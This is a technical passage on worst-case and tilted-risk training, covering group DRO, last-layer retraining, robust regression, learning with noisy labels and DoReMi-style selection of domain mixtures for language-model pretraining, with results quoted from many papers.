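ERM's worst-group accuracy is 22 points higher on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA than in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. The objective is the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the wider search over learning rates, penalties and batch sizes. Group DRO's lead over ERM on Waterbirds shrinks from 28 points to 1.6, which is less than the standard deviation of 3.4 across its runs.

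The min-max objective has a clear advantage over balancing only on MultiNLI, where it beats the next best method by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because negation words appear in only 7 per cent of the training pairs, so the shortcut is weak and the model needs other features anyway. Balancing the groups then sacrifices too much data for little benefit, while group DRO can use milder weights. This conjecture agrees with the convex theory, in which equal weights are right only by coincidence.

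Subsampling did surprisingly well even though it kept only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 5,548 of the 162,770 CelebA images. It took 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for group DRO. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, its mean worst-group accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, while equal sampling lost 12 and group DRO 10.3. The maximum-margin theory would explain this difference between deleting and reweighting examples. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a maximum-margin classifier, balancing the data by deleting examples can lower the worst-group error when the features have heavy tails.

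Model selection mattered as much as the training method. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO. Group DRO chosen by average accuracy scored 65.6, while ERM chosen by worst-group accuracy scored 73.5. Choosing by worst-group accuracy is a form of min-max optimisation over a short list of trained networks instead of over θ, so the "ERM" in these comparisons already includes some worst-case optimisation.

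### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier combines the features that earlier layers extract. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that ERM already learns good features of the birds and merely gives the background too much weight in this layer. They tested ERM-trained networks on birds against a plain grey background. On these images, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 per cent, close to the 94.7 per cent of a network trained on balanced data. For a network trained without any birds on the wrong background, it rose from 38.4 to 94 per cent.

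*Deep feature reweighting* trains a network by ERM, discards the last layer and fits a new one by logistic regression on a small balanced dataset. This dataset consists of validation images, with every group reduced to the size of the smallest, and the method averages the results over ten random selections. The only setting to tune is the strength of a penalty that removes unhelpful features. The reported worst-group accuracies, with those for group DRO in parentheses, were 92.9 per cent (91.4) on Waterbirds, 88.3 (88.9) on CelebA, 74.7 (77.7) on MultiNLI and 70.1 (69.9) on CivilComments.

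This method never minimises a maximum during training, yet it matches group DRO on three of the four tasks, with MultiNLI again the exception. The comparison is slightly unequal because the new last layer is trained on validation images, which group DRO uses only for tuning. For Waterbirds, the evenly split validation set probably contains about twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set.

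The features may also be unusually good here because the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without such pretraining on artificial images that combine a simple shortcut with a harder pattern. But when the shortcut was perfectly reliable in training and the harder pattern was a photograph of a car or truck, retraining could not fully recover the pattern. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve results for the worst group but remains susceptible to the shortcut.

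### Broader benchmarks and recent evaluations

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays, training more than 10,000 models. In its main setting, the groups are unknown during training and validation, so group DRO and the balancing methods use classes instead. The mean worst-group accuracy was 59.9 per cent for ERM, 64.5 for group DRO, 64.3 for equal sampling of the classes and 66.2 for retraining the last layer. CVaR over single examples scored 57.8, lower than ERM. This fits Hu and colleagues' warning about adversaries who can reweight every example separately.

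Yang and colleagues also balanced the data separately for the last layer and for the rest of the network. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

| Main problem in the data | Balancing for the last layer | Balancing for the other layers |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading shortcut | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| A rare class | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| A rare attribute, such as a demographic group | 0.0 | +1.1 |
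| Test groups missing from the training data | −0.4 | −0.4 |

This result supports Kirichenko and colleagues' claim about shortcuts, but it also shows that ERM's features are not good enough for every problem. No form of reweighting, including both kinds of balancing, helps with groups that are missing from the training data.

Good model selection needed less information than Idrissi and colleagues' results suggest. On six of the datasets, Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training. Compared with a perfect choice, stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points on average, and by 30.9 on one set of chest X-rays. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, lowered it by 1.8 points.

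Group DRO and last-layer retraining remain the standard baselines. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a generative method for the same problem, lists worst-group accuracies for both. Group DRO reaches 89.9 per cent on Waterbirds and 88.9 on CelebA, and last-layer retraining reaches 92.9 and 88.3. The retraining figures match those of Kirichenko and colleagues to the decimal, so they are probably not an independent replication. *SAGE* also lists results for Just Train Twice, which trains one network briefly and then trains another with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy is 81.1 per cent when the validation set has group labels and 40.6 when it does not.

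*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's final network by worst-group accuracy, including methods that train without group labels. This applies the same selection rule to every method, but the scores don't show what those methods would achieve for someone without group labels.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports more favourable results for group DRO. In networks that already relied on a shortcut, group DRO generally corrected the problem more strongly than last-layer retraining, but took longer to converge. On one artificial dataset, the biased network misclassified nearly all of the minority examples. Group DRO corrected about half of them but lost some accuracy on the majority.

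Without group labels, results are worse and less stable. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), CVaR over single images reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.1 per cent on Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 7.1. Worst-group accuracy fell to 58.0 per cent when the background matched the bird type in every training image.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists three difficulties with methods of this kind: the labels are hard to obtain, a handful of images does not cover the variety within a group, and several shortcuts at once divide the data into ever smaller groups. Two classes and five yes-or-no attributes already give 64 groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO with 64 such groups on CelebA, replacing the sex label with "wearing lipstick" and adding four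 irrelevant attributes. It still reached 78.9 per cent accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7 when trained with those four groups and 37.8 for ERM.

### The levelling-down objection

Improving results for the worst group usually worsens them for the other groups. In an example from Słowik and Bottou, a linear classifier trained by ERM correctly classifies 97 per cent of a majority group and 58 per cent of a minority group. Min-max training changes these figures to 83 and 82 per cent. If the majority made up 90 per cent of the population, overall accuracy would fall from 93 to 83 per cent.

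Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to a more extreme outcome they call *levelling down*. Many fairness methods require equal performance across groups on some measure, and a classifier can achieve this by getting worse for the better-served groups, or for everyone. In cancer screening, that would mean missing more cancers in one group without finding any more in another. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this harms people needlessly and can rarely be justified in practice.

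Min-max training minimizes the largest group loss, so criticism of equality as a goal does not directly apply to it. Making a better-off group worse does not reduce the largest loss. A min-max solution also cannot be worse for every group than some other θ, because that θ would then have a smaller largest loss. This answers the charge that worst-case training lowers every group's performance, at least for the training loss. The guarantee does not extend to new data, where some groups may lose more accuracy than others.

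When several solutions tie for the lowest worst-group loss, one of them may have needlessly high losses on all the other groups. Minimizing the tilted risk over groups at any finite tilt excludes such a solution, because lowering one group's loss without raising another's always lowers the tilted risk.

A noisy group can still cause something close to levelling down. In the two-group example with c = 1.5, min-max training leaves the small group 0.19 worse off and the large group 0.01 better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues would not strictly count this as levelling down, because the large group does benefit, but few people would accept the trade-off.

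The choice of measure can hide such losses. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026), which compares another method with balancing and group DRO on six datasets, treats average accuracy as highly misleading because a classifier can score well by using the shortcut. That is a good reason to report minority accuracy, but this alone does not show what the majority has lost. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. In a medical test, low precision means that many of the people flagged are healthy.

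Instead of equality, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, which require every group to reach a set level of performance but otherwise let training improve the average. In the two-group example with c = 0.5, if no group's loss may exceed 0.6, the lowest possible average loss is 0.556, at θ = 0.225, which lies between the ERM and min-max solutions. With c = 1.5, no θ can meet the limit, because the large group's loss never falls below 1.5. Setting a realistic limit therefore requires estimating each group's attainable loss, as the excess-loss remedy does.

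## Learning from corrupted data

A mistyped price or a cat labelled as a dog usually has a large loss under any sensible model. Worst-case training over single examples therefore pushes the model to fit such mistakes, and average-case training does so less strongly. With squared loss, a negative tilt can reduce the influence of a gross error to almost zero.

### How an outlier loses its influence

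Let r be the error on one example, meaning the prediction minus the target. The squared loss r² has slope 2r, and at a negative tilt the example's weight is proportional to e^{−|t|r²}. Apart from a normalising constant that all examples share, the example's pull on the prediction is

$$2r\,e^{-|t|r^2},\qquad\text{with derivative}\qquad 2\,(1-2|t|r^2)\,e^{-|t|r^2}.$$

The pull therefore grows with the error until |r| reaches 1/√(2|t|), then falls towards zero. This turning point is the bandwidth h from the centre-finding problem, and it equals 0.5 at t = −2.

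The logarithm does not change which θ is best, so minimising the tilted risk here means minimising the average of 1 − e^{−|t|r²}. Statisticians call this function the *exponential squared loss*, and Wang and co-workers based their 2013 regression method on it. It behaves like squared loss for small errors and levels off at 1 for large ones.

The *Huber loss*, which Peter Huber proposed in 1964, is quadratic up to a threshold k and linear beyond it, so an error's pull grows up to the threshold and then stays constant. The table compares the pulls, with k = 1 and the Huber loss scaled to match squared loss for small errors.

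| Error | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 |
| Huber loss, k = 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Squared loss, t = −2 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Suppose the 11 in the list 0, 1, 1, 2, 11 is a typing error. The mean is 3, the Huber estimate with k = 1 is 1.33, and the tilted solution at t = −0.05 is 1.02. If the typist had entered 1,100 instead, the mean would be 220.8, the Huber estimate would still be 1.33, and the tilted solution would be 1.00, the mean of the four correct numbers. A less obvious error, such as 4.7, does more harm to the tilted solution, moving it to 1.52.

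Under a convex loss, a point's pull on the fit never weakens as its error grows, because the slope of the loss never falls. The Huber loss keeps the slope constant for large errors, which is the most that convexity allows. A negative tilt can make the pull of large errors fade, but it introduces extra local minima.

Corruption also has a limited effect on the tilted risk itself. If losses are never negative, each e^{−|t|ℓ} lies between 0 and 1, so corrupting a share ε of the examples lowers their average A by at most ε. At a fixed θ, the tilted risk can then rise by at most

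$$\frac{1}{|t|}\log\frac{A}{A-\varepsilon}\qquad(\varepsilon<A).$$

At t = −2, a model with a tilted risk of 0.5 has A = 0.37, and corrupting 10 per cent of the data raises its risk by at most 0.16. But a single corrupted example can raise the average loss by any amount. Aminian and colleagues extend their generalisation bounds for negative tilts to training data with outliers.

All of this requires a moderate tilt, because the min-min limit is degenerate, and Li and colleagues never use it in practice. For regression they fixed t = −2, which suits the scale of their data, after finding that the test error varied by only 0.08 on average across the tilts they tried.

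### Regression with wrong targets

In their main regression test, Li and colleagues used a linear model to predict the activity of 4,085 chemical compounds from 411 features. They replaced a share of the training targets with random numbers centred on 5 and measured the root mean square error on clean test data. The oracle in the table is ERM trained only on the uncorrupted examples, which users could not identify in practice. Consistent robust regression is a method designed for corrupted targets.

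| Method | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted | 80% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.74 |
| Huber loss | 1.16 | 1.78 | 4.74 |
| Consistent robust regression | 1.10 | 1.51 | 4.07 |
| Tilted, t = −2 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| Oracle | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

At 80 per cent corruption, the Huber loss is no better than ERM. The wrong targets outnumber the right ones four to one, so they outweigh them even when each has only a constant influence on the fit. The tilted solution instead fits the densest part of the data, even if most of the data lie elsewhere.

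A rough calculation shows how much density matters. Suppose the correct targets scatter around the right prediction with standard deviation σ, and the wrong ones around another value with standard deviation s. After smoothing with bandwidth h, the heights of the two peaks are proportional to

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+h^2}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{s^2+h^2}}.$$

With 80 per cent corruption, the correct peak is higher only if the smoothed spread of the wrong targets is more than four times that of the correct ones. Li and colleagues give the noise distribution as N(5, 5). If the second 5 is a standard deviation and σ is about 1, as the oracle's error suggests, the correct peak is only slightly higher, at 0.17 compared with 0.16. The method would probably have failed if the noise had half that spread.

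The second test used 100 training examples and corrupted five of them, multiplying the features by 100 and the targets by 10,000. On housing data, this raised test error from 0.77 to 239 for ERM and from 0.76 to 163 for the Huber loss, but only from 0.745 to 0.753 for the tilted risk. The Huber loss limits the slope with respect to the prediction, but the gradient with respect to the parameters is that slope times the features, which are 100 times too large in the corrupted examples.

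The advantage disappears when the corrupted examples share a pattern. In synthetic two-dimensional regressions, a tilt of −2 fitted the clean points well despite random noise, but it failed at 40 and 80 per cent corruption when the corrupted points followed a different pattern. At 80 per cent, nothing in the data identifies the smaller pattern as the true one. At 40 per cent, the clean points are still the majority, so either the corrupted points lay closer together or training settled in the wrong local minimum. Li and colleagues therefore limit their claims to random noise.

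### Wrong labels in classification

Li and colleagues also corrupted labels at random in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and lowered t steadily from 0 to −2 while training a network. The table gives the percentage of clean test images classified correctly.

| Method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 71.9 | 28.4 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 80.5 | 75.0 | 43.3 |
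| Tilted | 79.5 | 76.8 | 45.5 |
| Oracle | 82.8 | 82.0 | 79.2 |

Generalised cross-entropy, the strongest competing method that needed no clean data, is itself a negative tilt. Its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label. Ordinary cross-entropy is −log p, so e^{tℓ} equals p^{|t|} for negative t, and the two objectives have the same minimisers when t = −q. Li and colleagues tried values of q up to 1, so the comparison is largely between a tilt of −2, introduced gradually, and milder tilts.

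There is a good reason for these losses to tolerate random labels. Suppose that chance replaces a share ε of the labels with labels drawn evenly from all K classes. At t = −1, training maximises the average probability of the given label. For an image whose true class has predicted probability p, the expected value of this is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\frac{\varepsilon}{K},$$

because the predicted probabilities of all the classes add up to one. The noise rescales the objective and adds a constant, so with enough data the best model is the same as with clean labels, even for a restricted model. At t = −2 the noise term is ε/K times the sum of the squared probabilities, which rewards confidence but favours no particular wrong class.

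With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, ERM would also work despite this noise. Even when 80 per cent of the labels are randomly replaced in this way, the correct label is still 3.5 times as common as any single wrong one. ERM fails in practice because a large network can memorise the wrong labels one by one. A negative tilt slows this memorising. At t = −2, an example whose label has probability 0.01 has a ten-thousandth of the slope it would have under ERM. The same weak gradient can stall training on clean, separable data. If training starts at t = 0, the network has time to learn the common patterns before the tilt suppresses the examples that do not fit them.

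These results are now mainly of historical interest. The experiments date from 2020, and even the oracle did worse than the network Soudry and colleagues trained in 2017, which reached 91 per cent on clean labels.

Knowing who supplied each label can help more than a better loss function. Li and colleagues simulated 100 annotators, 20 who were always right and 80 who answered at random, and applied a tilt of −2 to the annotators' average losses. Accuracy reached 82.5 per cent, as high as the oracle's, compared with 77.7 per cent for an earlier method that trains twice. A single large loss is weak evidence that a label is wrong, but an average over hundreds of labels easily separates a random annotator from a careful one.

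### Discarding the largest losses

*Trimmed-loss* training gives suspected examples no weight. In a 2019 version by Shen and Sanghavi, the user fits a model, discards the fraction ε of examples with the largest losses, fits again and repeats. This is the optimistic counterpart of CVaR, because the weights are chosen to minimise the weighted loss rather than maximise it, with no weight above 1/((1 − ε)N). As with a negative tilt, the result can depend on the starting point. With 60 zeros, 40 tens and a trim of 40 per cent, the estimate settles at 0 if it starts below 5 and at 6.67 if it starts above 5.

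*Small-loss selection* applies the same idea within training batches. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) still lists it among the most widely used ways of finding clean examples. The method relies on networks' tendency to learn clean patterns before they fit wrong labels. One weakness is that the share of wrong labels varies between batches. If 20 per cent of all labels are wrong, a batch of 128 contains about 26 wrong labels, give or take 4 or 5, so a fixed quota regularly keeps some wrong labels or discards some correct ones. Ranking the whole dataset before each epoch avoids this problem, but every example then has to pass through the network at least twice per epoch.

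The 2026 method replaces the quota with a threshold for each class on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the prediction and the label. Unlike cross-entropy, this divergence lies between 0 and 1. For a single label it depends only on p and ranks examples exactly as cross-entropy does, so a threshold on p would work equally well. The method also accepts an example as clean if its nearest neighbours all have the same label and fit that label well on average, which adds information that the example's own p does not contain.

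The method then reuses the examples it rejects, which a tilt or a trim would waste. If the network gives similar predictions for two altered versions of an image, the method treats the image as belonging to one of the known classes and trains on the network's own most likely labels. If the predictions differ, it treats the image as belonging to none of the known classes and teaches the network only which class the image does not belong to.

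*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) continues the work on loss functions, and *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) compares ways of finding wrong labels. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) studies labelling mistakes that depend on the example, as when people mislabel blurred photographs more often than sharp ones. The argument for random labels does not cover such mistakes. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) extends the study of wrong labels to language models.

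It can help to ignore small losses as well as large ones. The *close-k* loss of He and Zou trains on only the k examples nearest the decision boundary, leaving out both badly misclassified examples and easy ones. Its minimiser makes at most k − 1 more training errors than the best classifier of the same kind. Because the problem is hard to solve when k is small, training starts with all the examples and gradually reduces k, much as Li and colleagues lower t. On 94 standard datasets, with linear classifiers and the logistic loss, this schedule was significantly more accurate than training on the average loss for 27 per cent of the datasets and significantly worse for none. With small neural networks, it was better for 8 per cent and worse for 2 per cent.

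### Contamination before training and change after it

Worst-case and best-case training can both be called "robust". According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Huber coined "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that handle outliers, although DRO now usually gives outliers more weight.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference by the order of events. In DRO, the training data are sound, and conditions change after the statistician chooses θ. The change can be whichever one is worst for that θ, so the statistician minimises a maximum. In robust statistics, the data are contaminated before the statistician chooses θ, and future cases will follow the original, clean distribution. Because the contaminated data still contain information about that distribution, the statistician can look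 for a plausible corrected version of the data and fit θ to it, which means minimising over both the correction and θ.

The median is an example of such a double minimisation. Blanchet and colleagues cite a result by Jiang and Xie, who let an ally choose positive weights ω_i for the squared errors r_i², subject to the sum of 1/ω_i being n². Setting the derivatives to zero makes each weight proportional to 1/|r_i|, and

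$$\min_{\omega}\sum_{i=1}^n\omega_i r_i^2=\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|r_i|\right)^2.$$

The θ that minimises the right-hand side is the median. Weighting an error r by 1/|r| gives it a pull of constant size on the estimate, so this weighting treats large errors as the Huber loss does. A negative tilt instead reduces the weights exponentially as the loss grows, so the pull of large errors fades.

Double minimisation also has a guarantee for the standard problem of estimating a mean. Blanchet and colleagues describe an estimator that searches near the contaminated data for distributions whose mean changes little when a small share of the probability is removed. If the clean data have light tails, its error has the best possible dependence on the contamination, the dimension and the sample size. The guarantee requires restricting which corrected distributions count as plausible, which a plain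 negative tilt does not do.

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, put more emphasis on what the statistician assumes. If the clean distribution could be anything, nobody can tell an artificial outlier from a genuine rare case, so a cautious method has to take large losses seriously. If the clean distribution must belong to a known family, such as the normal distributions, the statistician can discount points that are implausible under that family. Chan and colleagues argue that a worst-case method restricted in this way no longer tends to emphasise large losses. They object that the justification for the optimistic formulation comes from its resemblance to classical estimators. On their account, the sign of the tilt should follow from assumptions about the clean data.

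### When a high loss has two possible causes

In many problems, the training data is contaminated and the model must also perform well on rare cases. A correctly labelled patient with a rare disease and a healthy patient with the wrong label may have equally high losses. The tilted weight depends only on the loss, so no value of t can raise one patient's weight and lower the other's. Treating them differently requires information other than the loss.

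The two-level tilt uses known groups, with a positive tilt between them and a negative one within them. Li and colleagues tested it on 6,590 examples from a medical dataset about HIV-1, reduced so that one class was 20 times as common as the other. They then reshuffled the labels of 30 per cent of the examples. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The DRO method penalises variable losses, and HAR regularises the model more strongly where the data are noisy or rare.

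| Method | Rare class, clean labels | Rare class, noisy labels | All examples, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.3 | 24.0 | 83.1 |
| DRO | 62.2 | 5.1 | 79.2 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 50.3 | 32.4 | 84.9 |
| Two-level tilt | 83.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 |
| HAR | 81.7 | 80.0 | 86.7 |

DRO improves accuracy on the rare class when the labels are clean and reduces it almost to zero when they are noisy. The two-level tilt avoids this collapse, but Li and colleagues used an inner tilt of −2 for the noisy data and none for the clean data, so a user would need to know whether the labels are noisy.

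The method did less well against systematic mistakes. In a version of CIFAR-10, 40 per cent of the labels in four classes were swapped with those of a similar class, such as cat with dog, and only a tenth of the images in those classes remained. Accuracy on the affected classes was 58.5 per cent with the two-level tilt, 52.9 with ERM and 63.5 with HAR. On the other classes, it was 91.3 per cent with the two-level tilt and 94.4 with ERM. HAR needs more computation because it trains the network twice.

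When the groups are unknown, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO* (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), propose discarding the largest losses before worst-case training. At each step, the method sorts the losses in a batch, drops the top share ε and applies CVaR or chi-square DRO to the rest. With a batch of 100, ε = 0.01 and CVaR with a share of 0.2, the worst example has no influence, the next 20 or so share all the weight, and the others have none. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes this filtering as an optimistic layer on top of a cautious method and adds a similar layer to its own method.

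Zhai and colleagues first tried to show that outliers make DRO unstable. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, both forms of DRO did worse than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then repeatedly trained a model by ERM and removed the 200 examples with the largest losses, until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. DRO became accurate and stable on the remainder. Flipping 20 per cent of the remaining labels made DRO inaccurate and unstable again but hardly affected ERM.

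The label-flipping test is convincing, but the removal test is less so. The best models predict reoffending correctly only about 69 per cent of the time, so the data on many of the 1,000 people removed were probably correct. Those people may have behaved differently than their records suggested.

The next table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. CelebA is again the hair-colour task and CivilComments the task of finding toxic comments. Each has 16 overlapping groups here.

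| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with discarding | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square DRO with discarding | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Discarding helped in every comparison, although the gain for chi-square DRO on CelebA is well within the margin of error. Average accuracy in that case fell from 83.9 to 82.2 per cent, which contradicts the researchers' statement that both measures always improved. Training also became steadier, with the standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy across epochs on CelebA falling from 21.5 to 16.8 points, still about twice that of ERM.

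The method still can't reliably distinguish errors from rare groups, because it judges examples by their losses alone. It assumes that errors have the largest losses and rare groups the next largest. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.005 and fell when ε was larger. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5 per cent of the data are noise. Another explanation is that the smallest group makes up only 0.8 per cent of the images, so discarding 1 per cent could remove the whole group. The theory requires ε to be at least the true share of outliers, and that share isn't guaranteed to be smaller than the smallest group.

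The settings are also hard to choose. Zhai and colleagues selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, and none of the rules they tried without those labels was satisfactory. The results in the table therefore depend on group labels, even though the method doesn't use them in training.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even at estimating a mean. Its error bound is also weaker than those of established methods. If the squared loss has a finite second moment, the bound of Zhai and colleagues allows an excess loss of order √ε, which means an error of order ε^(1/4) in an estimated mean. Established methods achieve ε^(3/4) under comparable assumptions. With 1 per cent contamination (ε = 0.01), and ignoring constants, these errors are 0.32 and 0.03.

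Filtering by loss can fail at this task when the data are high-dimensional. Suppose the correct points follow a standard normal distribution in 400 dimensions, so a typical one lies at a distance of 20 from the mean. The other 5 per cent of the data are wrong and all sit at a single point, also 20 from the true mean. They shift the overall mean by 1. The squared distance from this shifted mean is 361 for the wrong points and about 401 for a typical correct point. Discarding the 5 per cent of points with the largest losses would therefore remove only correct points, and a negative tilt would give the wrong ones extra weight.

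The wrong points are still easy to find from the variance of the data, which is about 20 in their direction and 1 in every other direction. Blanchet and colleagues describe algorithms that use variance in this way to remove suspicious points. For normally distributed data, the error of these algorithms does not grow with the number of dimensions.

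## Training language models on many domains and rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. This stage, *pretraining*, uses text from several *domains*, such as web pages, books and code. Developers then improve the model in *post-training*, often by letting it write answers and rewarding the good ones. Researchers have tried worst-case objectives at both stages. The most common post-training objective is a best-case tilt.

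### Choosing a pretraining mixture by worst-domain training

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses worst-group training to decide how much of each domain to include. It first trains a small *reference model* on default proportions. It then trains a *proxy model* of the same size to minimise its largest excess loss (its loss minus the reference model's) over the domains. The domain weights, averaged over the proxy's training run, set the proportions of a new dataset, on which a much larger model is trained by ERM.

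As in the image tasks, using the excess loss keeps the proxy's training from concentrating on text that no model can predict. But the reference here is a single model trained on all the domains, so an excess loss of zero means the proxy has matched that model on a domain, though a lower loss may still be possible.

The domain weights follow the group DRO algorithm, with η = 1 and the measured excess λ_j on domain j as the loss. Each batch draws equally from all domains, and every update mixes in 0.1 per cent of equal weights so that no domain's weight falls to zero. The algorithm needs non-negative losses, so Xie and colleagues set the excess to zero on every token where the proxy's loss is lower than the reference's, which changes the objective. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference's on half of a domain's tokens and 0.5 lower on the rest, the true excess is zero but λ_j is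 0.25. The domain may therefore gain weight only because the two models' losses differ on individual tokens.

The main test used the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains. The two small models had 280 million parameters each, and the large model had 8 billion. The weight of general web text rose from 11 to 61 per cent, while that of arXiv papers fell from 10.5 to 0.4 per cent. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 points higher than that of a baseline trained on the Pile's default mixture, and it reached the baseline's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8 per cent as much computation as training the large one.

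The loss also fell in all 22 domains, including the 13 whose weight had decreased. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples to learn very predictable text, that it can learn little from very unpredictable text, and that training on the domains in between also improves it on the others.

However, the model trained on the worst-case objective was not the one that did well. The next table compares its loss per token on held-out text with that of ERM on the default and new mixtures, at two sizes.

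| Training | 280M, worst domain | 280M, average | 1B, worst domain | 1B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| Worst-domain training (proxy) | 2.33 | 2.27 | 2.11 | 2.02 |
| ERM, DoReMi mixture | 2.19 | 2.13 | 1.92 | 1.83 |

At 1 billion parameters, worst-domain training gave a higher loss than the baseline in every domain, but the domain weights it learned still produced a better mixture for ERM. These weights also depended on the proxy's size. Moving from a 280-million-parameter proxy to a 1-billion-parameter one changed which web collection gained the most weight and made the resulting 8-billion-parameter model worse.

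Xie and colleagues suspect that the proxy does poorly because it multiplies losses by weights, whereas the final model sees more examples from the favoured domains. Doubling a domain's weight has the same average effect on the gradient as doubling its share of the batch, but the larger share also makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Weighting can sometimes work better, though. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) analyses a linear regression with two unrelated domains, each supplying half of every batch. Giving each domain its own learning rate lowers both losses, and no change of mixture with a shared learning rate can match both reductions.

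### Whether learned mixtures beat simple ones

The Pile's creators chose its default weights by judgement, so those weights may have been easy to beat. Xie and colleagues also tested DoReMi on the GLaM dataset, against a baseline that weighted eight domains equally. The first round of DoReMi did about as well as this baseline. Only a second round, with a reference model trained on the first round's weights, matched the performance of weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

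Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) also found equal weights hard to beat in a replication reported in *Aioli*. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of text sources and measured average *perplexity*, which is e raised to the loss per token. The table shows the perplexity with equal weights and how it changed with DoReMi or their own method, Aioli.

| Domains | Equal weights | DoReMi | Aioli |
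|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, Stack Exchange | 16.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| GitHub, C4 (web text) | 36.0 | +5.3 | −0.3 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | 47.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| arXiv, books, Stack Exchange | 35.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Common Crawl (web text), GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 | −0.2 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

DoReMi won three comparisons narrowly and lost two badly. Even the best of ten different mixtures, chosen on validation data after training on each, lost to equal weights in two of the six comparisons. Chen, Hu and their co-workers trace DoReMi's failures to its update rule, which uses only a domain's own loss and leaves out how training on one domain helps another. Aioli estimates those effects during training by switching between mixtures that each favour one domain and recording how every domain's loss changes.

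The models were small, and the test compared them on average perplexity, which DoReMi does not minimise. Because perplexity is e^{loss}, averaging it over domains ranks models exactly as a tilt of 1 over domains does. The test was therefore not quite average-case, since it gave hard domains some extra influence.

More recent work has mostly moved away from the worst-case objective. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method behind the mixture for Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They train many models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts the loss on each of 52 tasks from the mixture, and choose the mixture p that minimises

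$$\text{average predicted loss}(p)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|p_0),$$

where p₀ weights domains by their size and λ = 0.05. A cap keeps the mixture from repeating any domain's text more than a set number of times.

This has the form of the ally's problem for a negative tilt. If the predicted loss were linear in p, the solution would be p₀ tilted by −1/λ, which is −20 here. The tasks that define the loss all keep equal weight, and the optimiser chooses only the data the model trains on, so this is not best-case training. Without the KL penalty, the predicted loss was lower but the real models were worse, because the optimiser exploited errors in the prediction.

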